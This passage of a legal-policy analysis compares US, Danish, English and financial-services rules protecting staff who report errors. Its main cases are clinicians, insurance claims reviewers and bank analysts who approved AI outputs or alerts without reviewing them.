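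The guidance lists the Joint Commission's own process for serious events alongside reporting to PSOs, but does not explain the legal consequences of choosing one over the other. An accreditor cannot be a PSO, so a report written only for the accreditor would not become patient safety work product. Neither would a report to the Health AI Registry that the Coalition was planning, unless it went through a listed PSO. A clinician who wants the privilege therefore needs to know where the hospital sends its reports before writing one.

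The two organisations also promised "playbooks" and a voluntary certification programme based on them. It is unclear how far these plans and the registry have progressed. The guidance presents voluntary reporting as a way to avoid a "stifling regulatory burden", but it includes no way to compel hospitals to take part if too few do.

### Would clinicians disclose an AI error?

Research on this question is thin. Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, surveyed 109 healthcare workers in one university network in Timișoara, Romania. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated their confidence that they could explain, document and report an AI-related error. Legal and compliance staff averaged 3.8 and nurses 2.8. Nurses also scored lowest on access to reporting channels. In the American study from 2012, nurses filed 31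 of the 40 reports, so if low confidence among nurses is typical, many reports could be lost.

People who knew more about the rules on liability were more confident, even within the same profession. Training might therefore help, but the survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show that knowledge produces confidence. The 43 participants who had witnessed an AI error or near miss seem to have learned from it both how to report and why reporting might be dangerous. They were more confident about disclosure than the others (3.4 against 2.9) and more inclined to change their practice to protect themselves legally (3.6 against 3.2).

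The sample was small and not random, and included only 11 legal staff. Popa and colleagues call the study exploratory. It measured confidence, not actual reports, and it did not ask about an error that the respondent had approved without looking, which would be harder to admit than a fault in the software.

Existing reports of AI incidents do not fill the gap. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about medical devices that use machine learning, of which 16 per cent described actual harm and 4 per cent near misses. These reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm because nobody knows how often clinicians used the devices. They also seldom distinguish the AI's part in an incident from the user's.

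Sebin and Karaman Sebin also describe a study in 16 Kenyan clinics, where reviewers compared an AI system's recommendations with what clinicians recorded. The system gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of these recommendations (58 per cent) ended up in the final documentation. The study does not show whether the clinicians had read them. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. Still, the reviewers found the problem by comparing records, without any clinician having to admit to it.

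### A radiologist who reports unread approvals

Suppose a hospital uses AI to draft reports on chest X-rays, and a radiologist must view each image before signing. The schedule leaves too little time for this, so for six months the radiologist signs most drafts without opening the images. The radiologist describes this in the hospital's patient safety system, and the hospital sends the description to its PSO.

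The description very likely qualifies as patient safety work product, because it could help to prevent missed diagnoses. The radiologist acted knowingly, every day and as the employer expected, but this does not affect whether the description qualifies. The Act therefore covers reports about a wider range of conduct than the aviation waiver does, though the person reporting gets less in return. The approval log is an original record, which the definition excludes.

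| Who wants the evidence | The radiologist's report | The approval log |
|---|---|---|
| A patient who sues | Privileged | Available |
| The licensing board | Privileged | Available |
| The police | The hospital may hand it over if it reasonably believes they need it for a crime | Available |
| A prosecutor at trial | Only after a judge's private review | Available |
| The hospital | Already has it | Already has it |

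The log will show that the radiologist signed hundreds of drafts without opening the images. A patient's lawyer can also question the radiologist under oath, because the privilege protects the report but not the underlying facts. The privilege mainly protects the radiologist's explanation, such as an admission that they had noticed errors in the drafts and went on signing.

If no patient was harmed, there may be no crime to prosecute. But if the hospital billed Medicare for a doctor's reading of each image, prosecutors might treat the bills for unread images as false claims. The radiologist would have to show that the hospital had designed the schedule and knew it would leave images unread. Colleagues' earlier complaints would help, but they are privileged if they too went through the patient safety system. The radiologist could still describe the schedule in court, and the hospital's rotas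 are ordinary business records, so they are not privileged.

The hospital could dismiss the radiologist and cite the unread images, and a court would then have to decide whether the images were the real reason. If the hospital had tolerated the practice for six months and acted only after the report, the radiologist would have a good argument that the dismissal was retaliation. A hospital that claims to have a just culture might also be embarrassed to punish someone for keeping to the schedule it set.

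The Act corresponds to confidentiality without a waiver in the earlier model of the claims reviewer's choices. At best, this leaves a reviewer who reports no worse off than one who stays silent.

### Why the claims reviewer may fall outside the Act

The insurer's claims reviewer is in a weaker position because the Act covers those who provide care, and neither an insurer nor a reviewer without a clinical licence is a provider. Such a reviewer's account of 380 unread approvals a day is not privileged, even if the reviewer sends it to a PSO.

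A reviewer who is a licensed doctor, like Cigna's medical directors, has a better argument, since the definition of "provider" includes individual physicians. The doctor could try to report to a PSO independently, but a court would have to accept that the report could improve patient safety, health care quality or outcomes. That is plausible when an insurer must approve a treatment in advance, because a wrong refusal can delay the treatment. It is harder to argue for a system like PxDx, which refuses payment after the patient has had the test.

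Even a doctor who won that argument would get no job protection from the Act. Its ban on retaliation applies only to "a provider", so it does not bind an insurer that employs doctors to review claims. The doctor would need a state law such as California's section 1102.5. The insurer could not set up its own PSO either, because the Act bars health insurers and their component organisations from being PSOs.

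The Act lets the federal health department add to the definition of "provider" by regulation, so the department could protect claims reviewers without new legislation. If it added insurers, the ban on retaliation would cover their staff. But an insurer could then claim the privilege for its reviewers' complaints about the quota, and a patient suing over a refused claim might never see those complaints.

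## Denmark and England: reports and testimony protected by statute

The US Patient Safety Act restricts who can see a clinician's report. Denmark also forbids employers, regulators and courts from punishing health staff because of what they reported. England has no such general rule, but it protects what staff tell a national body that investigates safety incidents.

### What Danish law forbids

Danish health staff have had a duty to report "unintended events" since January 2004. These are errors and other events in health care that harmed a patient, or could have, and that the patient's illness did not cause. Section 201 of the Health Act now protects staff who report. In the English version given by the Health Foundation, a British charity, a professional who reports "shall not as a result of such reporting be subjected to" disciplinary measures by the employer, supervisory action by the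 health authority or criminal sanctions by the courts.

The statutory protection covers employment, licensing and prosecution. Civil claims are less of a threat in Denmark than in the United States, because since 1992 a patient insurance scheme has compensated injured patients without requiring them to sue and prove liability (Birkeland, 2018, *Sundhedspersoners strafansvar for grovere eller gentagen forsømmelse eller skødesløshed*).

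The reports are confidential. Staff send them to their region or municipality, where only the people who work on such reports may know who wrote them, according to Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven* (2025), a bill from the Danish health ministry. The region or municipality removes the names before passing a report to the national database. Section 201 now also protects staff mentioned in a colleague's report.

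The law bars only sanctions imposed "as a result of" a report. Styrelsen for Patientsikkerhed, the authority that supervises health staff, warned regions and municipalities in a letter, *Korrekt håndtering af rapporterede utilsigtede hændelser* (2018), that the law does not stop sanctions that have another basis, such as a patient's complaint. The authority also told them not to send it any reports to support a concern about an individual.

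Section 201 therefore works much like use immunity, but also binds employers and regulators. It may go further, since an inquiry that an employer opens only because of a report is arguably a result of that report, even if the employer then relies entirely on computer logs. But the employee would have to show that the report prompted the inquiry.

### How much staff report

Staff reported 5,740 events in the law's first twelve months (Anhoej and Pedersen, *The Danish patient safety experience*). By 2021 the annual total was 326,416 (Styrelsen for Patientsikkerhed, *Dansk Patientsikkerhedsdatabase årsberetning 2021*). Much of the increase came from extending the scheme beyond hospitals, for example to municipal care, so the higher total does not show that hospital staff became more open.

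The number of hospital reports has changed less. It fell from 51,039 in 2013 to 42,797 in 2016, according to The Copenhagen Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017). Public hospitals made 48,976 reports in 2024 (OUH's *Årsrapport for patientsikkerhed 2024*), even though the government had narrowed the duty to report in 2023. Staff now have to report only events with serious or potentially serious consequences, and others they think people could learn from.

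These numbers include only a small share of incidents. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites a Danish estimate that staff reported only 4 per cent of incidents. The American inspector general's figure for 2008 was 14 per cent. The two studies may have counted different things, but neither suggests that a ban on sanctions is enough to make people report. The Danish article lists tiredness, lack of time and awkward forms among the reasons for not reporting, which section 201 does not address.

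For *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective* (2010), Jensen, Christensen and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed key people. They found no evidence that the law had made patients safer, despite its considerable cost. The law was then only six years old, and such an effect would be hard to detect, but no later study seems to have overturned the finding.

### The Svendborg doctor

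On the night of 5 August 2013, a 66-year-old man with insulin-treated diabetes came to Svendborg hospital with stomach pains. A trainee doctor spoke to him for about half an hour, admitted him for observation and told staff to continue his usual medicine. She noticed that nobody had measured his blood sugar and, as the courts later accepted, asked a nurse to do it, but she did not write the request in the record. The nurse did not measure it, and testified that he had not known the man was diabetic. At about nine in the morning a care assistant found the patient unresponsive. He had severe brain damage, probably from low blood sugar, and died four weeks later.

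Prosecutors charged the doctor under a law that punishes "more serious or repeated neglect or carelessness" by health staff with a fine or up to four months in prison. They accused her of failing to order frequent measurements, plan the treatment of the patient's diabetes and follow up the missing result. The local court acquitted her in April 2017. In August a higher court convicted her and fined her 5,000 kroner. On 28 March 2018 the Supreme Court acquitted her by four votes to three (Højesteret (2018)).

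The majority relied on how the ward worked. All the emergency department's health staff who testified broadly agreed that nurses contacted the doctor about abnormal results, so the doctor could expect to hear if something was wrong. She could also expect a blood sugar measurement with the morning medicine, about four hours later. The three dissenting judges thought that no ward custom could excuse the lack of a plan, because any doctor should know that such a patient's blood sugar can fall dangerously low. They also noted that, by her own account, she had not been unusually busy.

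The judgments cite the patient record, the autopsy, expert opinions, her police interview and the staff's testimony. They do not mention an incident report. Section 201 would therefore not have stopped this prosecution, whether or not she had filed one.

The charge did not mention the missing entry in the record, although many doctors believed that the case was about it. Jens Peter Christensen, one of the majority judges, corrected this belief in a newspaper article (Danmarks Domstole (2018)). The belief had some basis, since the court that convicted her pointed out that she had written nothing down, and prosecutors argued in the Supreme Court that this made her other failings worse.

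After the conviction, Vangsnes, an anaesthetist and editor of Norway's medical journal, wrote about the case in *Det kunne ha vært meg* ("It could have been me"). The Local reported that the chair of the Danish Medical Association welcomed the acquittal and said doctors sometimes have to decide quickly and on incomplete information. Even so, a year later one doctor told Dagens Medicin, in *Svendborg-sagen*, that they went home each day a little worried that they had missed something.

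The trainee said she had lost confidence that others would follow her instructions. She moved into research and did not expect to treat patients again.

More reports came from Danish hospitals in 2024 than in 2016, the last full year before the conviction, and none of the above shows that staff reported less. Reports might have risen further without the case, but it evidently did not cause a lasting collapse in reporting.

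### The supervisor who skimmed her note

Prosecutors also charged the trainee's supervisor, a surgeon whose review was closer to nominal approval than hers. He told the court that he had "read or skimmed" her note, probably quickly, while going through his patients, often between four and twelve, before the morning meeting. He was looking for anything that needed surgery and assumed that such a careful colleague had the rest under control. She saw his initials on the blood tests and a short note from him, took this to mean that he had gone through the record, and relied on his check.

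Both lower courts acquitted him, and only her case went to the Supreme Court. A senior doctor from the ward testified that a supervisor could not read everything and had no duty to. The regulator's expert witness thought the surgeon should have noticed the missing measurement. But he said that if a hospital's instructions were inadequate, one could pursue only the person who wrote them, not the doctor who followed them. He added that a doctor always keeps some responsibility.

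This testimony is not a ruling, but it is unusually favourable to someone who works as the employer expects. It would be less useful to a nominal approver. The surgeon did look at the note, and the hospital expected him to look only for surgical problems, whereas a nominal approver may have signed to certify a full review.

Birkeland describes an older case that is less favourable to operators. In the early 1980s a doctor on a home visit talked to a man who had just had a seizure and watched him walk to the door, but did not examine him. The man died the same day. A court fined the doctor 2,000 kroner, relying on expert advice that making no clinical examination at all would be serious neglect. A Danish court could reach the same conclusion about an operator who never opened the file they were supposed to review.

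### Who should hold the reports

In 2024 the Danish government proposed to abolish the reporting duty, its protection and the national database as part of a plan to cut 1,000 state jobs. Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed's *Høringssvar om UTH i sundhedsvæsenet* (2024) called this completely unacceptable. The society, whose board includes doctors, nurses, patients and local government, also criticised the existing system for being too bureaucratic and for having the same authority collect reports and discipline staff. Formal barriers separated the two functions, but the society thought staff might still doubt them.

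The government gave way after what Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed's *Årsberetning 2024* (2025) describes as a massive fight. It kept section 201 and transferred the database to the regions, with effect from May 2025. The regions run the hospitals, so the transfer moved the reports away from the regulator and to the employer.

*Adverse event reporting in healthcare* (Pacian and Piekut, 2026) cites a study covering 15 per cent of Polish hospitals, which found that law enforcement requests for information can deter reporting.

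### England's protected investigations

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates patient safety problems in England. It began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022, replacing a branch that had done similar work since 2017 without statutory powers. HSSIB looks for weaknesses in systems and does not assign blame or liability. It can require people to answer questions, but they may refuse if the answer might incriminate them.

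The Act prohibits HSSIB from disclosing "protected material", a rule often called the "safe space". Material is protected if HSSIB holds it for its investigations, it relates to a safety incident, and nobody has lawfully made it public. This includes interviews, notes and documents, but not the hospital's own copy of a document, which the police or a patient's lawyer can still get from the hospital.

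There are exceptions. HSSIB can disclose what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients, for example. Anyone else who wants protected material, including a coroner or the police, has to apply to the High Court. The court may order disclosure only if the interests of justice outweigh two kinds of harm:

- the disclosure might deter people from giving information to present or future investigations
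- it might make it harder to improve the safety of care.

HSSIB's staff and others connected with it commit a crime, punishable by a fine, if they knowingly or recklessly disclose protected material without authority. HSSIB's final reports are public, but courts and professional tribunals cannot use them to decide liability or discipline unless the High Court allows it.

It is unclear whether anyone has yet won an order under this test, but an aviation case suggests how courts might apply it. After an aircraft crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked the High Court for material held by accident investigators. The court refused to release the pilot's interviews, because doing so might deter pilots from talking to investigators, but it released cockpit film. By analogy, an operator's explanation would have strong protection and a recording of their screen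 would have much less.

HSSIB may not stay independent. In July 2025 a review for the government by Penny Dash recommended making it a separate branch of the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects and regulates care providers. The government accepted this, but the move requires new legislation, and it is unclear how far that has progressed. The recommendation, which would place protected testimony and regulation in the same organisation, came two months after Denmark separated them. The statutory prohibition could survive the move, but a nurse deciding whether to talk may care more that the request comes from the regulator.

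### Hadiza Bawa-Garba's reflective notes

Much of British doctors' fear about candour comes from the prosecution of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician. In February 2011 she was treating Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with sepsis, at Leicester Royal Infirmary. She had recently returned from maternity leave, a computer failure delayed test results, and the consultant in charge was away for part of the day. She failed to recognise how ill Jack was, and he died that evening. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended two-year prison sentence.

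A professional tribunal suspended her from practice for a year, taking the hospital's failings into account. The General Medical Council (GMC), the doctors' regulator, thought this too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court struck her off the register. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

Trainee doctors in Britain write reflective notes about their mistakes as part of their training, and many came to believe, wrongly, that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's notes to convict her. Medical Protection, which supported her defence, stated that the notes were not part of the evidence before the jury. The fear was still reasonable, because nothing in the law would have prevented prosecutors from seeking them. Some doctors said they would stop writing candid notes.

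The government asked Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review how the law treats fatal errors in health care. The Williams review, published in June 2018, recommended that the GMC lose its right to appeal against its own tribunal's decisions, and that regulators lose the power to demand reflective notes when investigating a doctor's fitness to practise. It did not propose a legal privilege for the notes, so a judge can still order a doctor to produce them. The government accepted the recommendations.

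The safe space would have given Bawa-Garba only limited help. It would have protected an interview with HSSIB, but prosecutors had the medical records and testimony from her colleagues and expert witnesses.

### What bereaved families lose

Some bereaved families and Action against Medical Accidents, a charity for injured patients, have objected that a safe space can hide the truth. Families who have fought a hospital for years have little reason to trust another institution that withholds information for the public good. Suppose a doctor tells HSSIB that they never looked at a scan. HSSIB may publish a report on workloads in radiology without naming the doctor or the hospital, and the patient's parents might never learn why nobody saw the tumour. To find out, they would have to persuade the High Court that their interest in justice outweighs the effect on future witnesses.

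HSSIB's supporters reply that without the protection the doctor might have said nothing, leaving the parents no better informed and the next patient in more danger. Families can still obtain the records, sue and ask questions at an inquest. Since 2014, English hospitals have had a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients or relatives about serious safety incidents and to apologise.

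The reply is convincing when the facts can be found elsewhere. It is weaker when approval was nominal, because that may not be apparent from the hospital's record. There is also little evidence that protection is necessary. HSSIB's predecessor completed investigations for six years without a statutory safe space, so evidently many staff will talk without one, though perhaps not about their own worst conduct.

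The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, introduced by the government in September 2025, would strengthen the families' position by requiring public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and inquests. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly failed to do so could face up to two years in prison. Supporters call the bill the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster that killed 97 Liverpool football fans and the police cover-up that followed. In January 2026 the government postponed the bill's next stage in the House of Commons because of a dispute about the intelligence services. It is unclear whether Parliament has since passed it.

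The bill punishes concealment and protected reporting makes it safer to tell the truth, so a country can have both. But the bill could require people to say in public what they had reported in confidence. A doctor at a public hospital could tell HSSIB in confidence about approving AI output without reading it, then have to volunteer the same facts at an inquest, in front of the family and the press. The safe space would still cover the interview, but the doctor would have made its contents public. Witnesses at inquests can already refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and a doctor in this position would probably need to rely on that.

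A legislature could reduce the conflict by letting the family hear the operator's account while barring its use to punish the operator. Denmark's compensation scheme makes this easier, because families there can be paid without proving fault. Such a rule would not satisfy those who want someone held to account.

### The unread X-rays under both laws

Take again the radiologist who signed AI-drafted reports on chest X-rays for six months without opening most of the images.

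In Denmark, the radiologist could report this as an unintended event. The definition depends on whether an error harmed a patient or could have. Unlike the American aviation waiver, it does not require the person to have acted inadvertently. The radiologist followed the routine deliberately but did not intend any patient to go without a diagnosis. A lawyer might object that a deliberate routine is not "unintended", but excluding it would leave out the kind of risk that the law exists to find. If the missed diagnoses could be serious, the radiologist would have a duty to report.

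The hospital could not discipline the radiologist because of the report, nor could the regulator or the courts punish them for it. This protection goes further than the American Patient Safety Act, under which a judge can admit such a report in some criminal cases. But if a patient complained, the authority could obtain the approval log and use it to start a case. The radiologist could then cite the Svendborg judgment to argue that courts should consider how the department really worked. However, the trainee in that case had asked a colleague to make the check and expected it to happen, whereas the radiologist knew that nobody was looking at the images.

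In England, the radiologist could contact HSSIB, which would probably have to treat the account as protected material. But HSSIB chooses what to investigate and completes few investigations, so it might do nothing. If it did act, it could tell the CQC or the hospital that the impossible schedule was a continuing risk to patients. It could do so without naming the radiologist, but colleagues in a small department would soon guess who had reported it.

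The English protection covers the testimony but does not bar punishment. The hospital could still use the log to dismiss the radiologist, and the GMC could still use it to bring a case. Whistleblowing law might help the radiologist against the hospital, though the two sides would again dispute the real reason for the dismissal.

Reporting forms may also need to change before operators submit such accounts. Pacian and Piekut propose that a future national register record algorithmic errors and AI-related incidents. A form limited to software errors would miss months in which operators approved outputs without reading them and the software happened to be right.

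Neither country's law gives much protection to a claims reviewer at an insurer. The Danish duty to report and its protection concern health care and medicines, and HSSIB investigates incidents that occur while care is being provided. A decision about who pays for a treatment would usually fall outside both, even when it determines whether the patient gets the treatment.

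## Financial-services rules for people who report their own part in wrongdoing

Danish and English law protect people who report on patient care, which leaves out most staff at banks and insurers. Finance has its own rules for people who come forward, and some cover deliberate wrongdoing, which the aviation waiver excludes. Three of these rules are easy to confuse. A safe harbor for suspicious-activity reports stops people from suing a bank for reporting them. The whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays for information. Only leniency programmes forgive what the reporter did, sparing people who confess to a crime and help to convict others.

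### Reports about a customer's money

American banks use software that flags unusual transactions. An analyst looks at each alert and either closes it or passes it on. If the bank then suspects a crime, it files a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. An analyst who closes alerts without reading them gives nominal approval, much as the claims reviewer does.

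Congress created the safe harbor for these reports in 1992. It protects banks and their employees from civil liability for filing a report or for what it discloses, according to FinCEN's *Federal Court Reaffirms Protections for Financial Institutions*. Wolters Kluwer's *Liability shield* gives an older version of the wording, which provides that they "shall not be liable to any person" for the disclosure or for failing to tell the customer about it. Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018) notes that courts have disagreed about the extent of this protection. One federal appeals court held in 1997 that the bank must suspect a violation in good faith, but another held in 1999 that the statute contains no such condition.

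Neither reading helps an analyst who closed 300 alerts unread, because the safe harbor covers lawsuits over a report, and the analyst's problem is the reports the bank never filed. Under a clause Congress added in 2001, the safe harbor also gives no immunity from civil or criminal actions by the government, so a regulator can still penalise the bank or the analyst for failing to monitor.

The claims reviewer could argue that the safe harbor covers them too, because the statute's definition of a financial institution includes insurance companies. Even if a court agreed, the safe harbor would only block lawsuits over the reviewer's disclosure, and a patient's lawsuit would be over the refused claim.

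### Who paid when nobody read the alerts

U.S. Bank capped its software's alerts at the number its staff could handle. When it later rechecked some of the old transactions without the cap, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more suspicious-activity reports, about one for every eleven alerts. The bank agreed in 2018 to pay $613 million. Two years later FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, its former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to act on warnings about problems that included a shortage of investigators.

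U.S. Bank's software never raised those alerts, so nobody there closed them unread. Rabobank's Californian subsidiary came closer to nominal approval, because it kept a "Verified List" of customers whose transactions staff did not investigate further, even when the software flagged them. George Martin, who managed the investigations, admitted to helping the bank fail in its duty to monitor. In December 2017 he signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors postpone a charge and drop it if the person keeps to the terms. His terms included cooperating. Two months later the bank pleaded guilty to obstructing its regulator and forfeited more than $368 million.

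In both cases the authorities took action against people who set or ran the policy. It is unclear whether any regulator has penalised a junior analyst merely for closing alerts unread. Two prominent cases are not enough to tell, and a bank can dismiss an analyst without the dismissal appearing in enforcement records.

An analyst who reports having closed alerts unread to meet a target may have little protection against dismissal. A federal law bars insured banks from retaliating against employees who report violations to a regulator, but it does not protect anyone who "deliberately causes or participates in" the violation. The analyst did not plan the violation but did participate in it, so this law would probably not protect them. A 2020 law on reports of price-fixing mainly excludes people who "planned and initiated" the crime, so a salesperson who followed orders in a cartel would keep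 their protection.

### What the SEC pays for

Since 2010, the SEC has paid people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The award is between 10 and 30 per cent of the money collected (SEC, 2020). The programme also bans retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee of a listed company who tells only a manager has to rely on an older law.

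Two of the SEC's rules deal with whistleblowers who took part in the violation. Under Rule 21F-15, which CustomsMobile's *No amnesty* reproduces, the SEC can still bring a case against a whistleblower who helps it, though it will take their cooperation into account. Rule 21F-16, in eCFR's *Awards to whistleblowers who engage in culpable conduct*, excludes from the award calculation any sanctions that the whistleblower pays, as well as those a company pays if its liability is based substantially on conduct that the whistleblower "directed, planned, or initiated".

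Suppose the SEC fines a listed insurer $50 million for telling investors that a doctor reviews every denial. A claims reviewer who signed unread denials to meet a quota did not plan the practice, so the fine counts toward the reviewer's award, which could be between $5 million and $15 million. The fine doesn't count for the manager who designed the quota, who therefore falls below the $1 million threshold for an award and gets nothing. A rule on nominal approval could use the same distinction, because it depends on who set up the practice and not on whether the reporter acted knowingly. Under the SEC's rules, though, the distinction affects only the award, and the reviewer could still face a penalty.

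The programme also covers only violations of securities law, such as false statements to investors, and most bad claims decisions involve no such violation. Bank analysts face another obstacle, because the SEC does not normally pay people whose main job is compliance unless they have reported internally and then waited 120 days, or meet another exception.

An award is also far from certain. In the 2023 financial year the SEC received more than 18,000 tips and paid 68 people. Those awards were for tips from earlier years, and many tips are worthless, so a reviewer with good evidence would have better odds than the figures suggest. In the earlier model, where the full official penalty was 100, the reviewer lost 70 by reporting without a waiver and 5 by staying silent. With a one-in-ten chance of an award, the award would have to be worth more than 650 for reporting to be the better choice.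 Some SEC awards are that large, but few people would risk their licence in the hope of getting one.

### Bradley Birkenfeld

Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker, worked for the Swiss bank UBS in Geneva from 2001 to 2005 and helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities. In 2007 he went to the Justice Department and described the business. He asked for immunity, but the department refused. He pleaded guilty in June 2008 to conspiring to defraud the United States.

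At Birkenfeld's sentencing in August 2009, a prosecutor doubted that the government would have discovered the scheme without him. Prosecutors still asked for 30 months in prison, arguing that he had concealed his dealings with his biggest client, the property developer Igor Olenicoff. The judge gave him 40 months. Birkenfeld's supporters reply that he named Olenicoff to a Senate committee, and that he had wanted a Justice Department subpoena to protect him from Swiss secrecy law.

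UBS paid $780 million and handed over the names of thousands of clients. Birkenfeld left prison in August 2012, and the next month the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) awarded him $104 million, 26 per cent of $400 million that the government had collected. In 2014 a Florida jury acquitted Raoul Weil, who had run the bank's wealth-management business.

The SEC's programme did not exist when Birkenfeld came forward and might have paid him nothing, although his award is sometimes cited as an argument for it. The SEC's law denies an award to anybody convicted of a crime related to the case, whereas the tax law denies one to a convicted whistleblower only if the conviction arises from planning and initiating the scheme.

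He was also much more culpable than a claims reviewer, because he sought out clients and profited from them. But his case shows that a reward programme has little to do with leniency. The IRS valued his information at $104 million, yet the prosecutors who had received the same kind of information two years before his sentencing still wanted him in prison.

### Terms published in advance

In Nevada's robo-signing case, Tracy Lawrence got a plea bargain only after investigators came to her home. Some federal prosecutors now publish the terms on which they will not prosecute people who report first. A Justice Department official said in a speech, *Criminal Division's Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals*, that the aim is for insiders to disclose wrongdoing "before we discover it through other means".

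The department's Criminal Division in Washington set out its terms in *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program on Voluntary Self-Disclosures for Individuals* (2024). Someone who meets all of them "will receive" a non-prosecution agreement, a contract in which prosecutors promise not to charge the person. In Manhattan, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York has its own version, the *SDNY Whistleblower Non-Prosecution Pilot Program* (2025). In Chicago, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois replaced a 2024 pilot with its *Individual Self-Disclosure Program* (2026), which took effect in May.

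| | Washington, April 2024 | Manhattan, January 2025 | Chicago, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it offers | Non-prosecution agreement | Non-prosecution agreement | Immunity by letter, a deferred or non-prosecution agreement, or a lighter sentence |
| Does the reporter need to help prosecute someone else? | Yes, an equally or more culpable person or organisation | Yes, an equally or more culpable person | Preferred, but not essential |
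| What if the government already knows? | Not eligible | Not eligible | Counts against the reporter, who is ineligible if already under criminal investigation |
| Senior people | Excludes chief executives, finance chiefs and leaders of the scheme | Excludes the same people, and whoever controls the company | No automatic exclusion, but seniority counts |
| Public employees | Excludes government officials at any level | Excludes elected or confirmed officials and federal investigators | Generally excludes elected officials and federal law enforcement officers |

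All three programmes call for a full confession and full cooperation, which can include testifying, and all three can require the reporter to give up profits and compensate victims. They also exclude violent crime, though Chicago's programme allows a few exceptions. In Washington and Manhattan, any previous conviction for fraud or dishonesty disqualifies the reporter, but prosecutors in both places can still make a deal with someone who does not meet the terms.

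None of the programmes creates a right that a court would enforce. Manhattan's prosecutors reserve "sole discretion" to decide whether someone has met their conditions. In Chicago, a lawyer can at least describe the client's conduct in full and hear what prosecutors might offer before naming the client. This reduces the uncertainty that kept the reviewer silent in the earlier model, but the reviewer first has to pay for a lawyer.

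### The claims reviewer asks for leniency

The claims reviewer made the 380 unread approvals a day deliberately, but that does not rule out leniency, because all these programmes exist for people who knew what they were doing. The reviewer also did not lead the scheme, and Washington's pilot covers health care fraud by companies with 50 or more employees.

But the reviewer first has to say that a crime took place. The most likely one is a federal offence of knowingly and wilfully making false statements about payment for health care, but clicking "approve" may not count as making a statement. If it doesn't, there is no crime to forgive, yet the reviewer has still given prosecutors a confession that could reach a licensing board or a patient's lawyer. Pilots don't face this problem because the aviation waiver lets them report a mistake without calling it a crime.

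The reviewer also needs to offer prosecutors someone else to pursue. Asking for 400 decisions a day is not a crime in itself, so to convict the manager who set that quota, prosecutors would have to prove that the manager knew the signatures were false. That would be hard if the manager had been careful never to ask how the reviewer got through the files. Washington's terms help a little because they accept an "entity" as the more culpable party, so prosecutors could target the insurer itself.

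Washington also excludes people whose crime involved "substantial patient harm". That probably makes sense for a surgeon who performed unnecessary operations for money. For a reviewer, it means leniency is least certain when a denial they didn't read may have killed someone, and they usually can't know whether it did. Manhattan's policy does not mention patient harm.

A caseworker who approves AI recommendations at a state benefits agency may count as a government official and so be ineligible in Washington, but would normally be eligible in Manhattan.

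Even a successful applicant still faces much of the risk, because these agreements do not bind employers or licensing boards, and a federal prosecutor's promise does not normally bind a state prosecutor. Lawrence and RaDonda Vaught both faced state charges, so a federal agreement would not have prevented either prosecution.

In the earlier model, prosecution accounted for 40 of the total penalty of 100. Removing it reduces the loss from reporting from 70 to 46, still far above the 5 for silence. The figure of 46 may be too low, because it assumes a 60 per cent chance that the reviewer incurs the remaining penalties. A reviewer who has confessed in full and may have to testify in open court could be almost certain to incur them. The loss would then be about 70 (60 plus 10 for retaliation), the same as without leniency.

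### Which programme still applies in 2026

The Criminal Division still listed its pilot on the Justice Department's *Corporate Enforcement* page after it revised its policy for companies in March 2026. But in August a new rule moved health plan fraud to a separate National Fraud Enforcement Division, according to King & Spalding's *DOJ's National Fraud Enforcement Division Is Open for Business* (2026). The pilot covers only Criminal Division investigations, and it is unclear whether the new division will honour it. A claims reviewer may therefore no longer be able to use the pilot, although a bank's alert analyst probably still can.

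On 20 October, the new division announced its own reward scheme, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 for tips that lead to criminal charges, without waiting for a conviction or a large fine (Justice Department, 2026). This would suit a witness who needs money soon, perhaps after losing their job. But the Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) excludes anyone who "actively" participated in the fraud. A colleague who sat beside the claims reviewer and signed nothing could therefore claim the money, but the reviewer probably could not, despite knowing more.

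The Criminal Division's separate award programme is slightly more generous to participants. It pays nothing to people who "meaningfully participated" (whistleblower.law, *DOJ Corporate Whistleblower Program*), but it accepts a "minimal participant", someone "plainly among the least culpable" (Ballard Spahr (2026)). The department revised the programme in July 2026 to let more people claim, mainly those whose information might also qualify under another programme, according to Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants*.

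Someone who signed 95,000 unread files in a year might count as a "minimal participant" under the federal sentencing guidelines. According to the commentary on the guidelines, performing an essential task does not decide the matter, and it is also relevant how well the person understood the scheme and whether they had a say in planning it. Those points favour the reviewer, who was necessary to every decision but controlled none of them. A reviewer who understood why nobody had time to read the files would have a harder case.

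### When the employer reports first

The rules also give employers good reason to report their own wrongdoing quickly. According to the department's *Corporate Enforcement* page, a company that receives a whistleblower's internal report can still qualify for a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it if it discloses the matter within 120 days and meets the other conditions. This applies even if the whistleblower reaches prosecutors before the company does.

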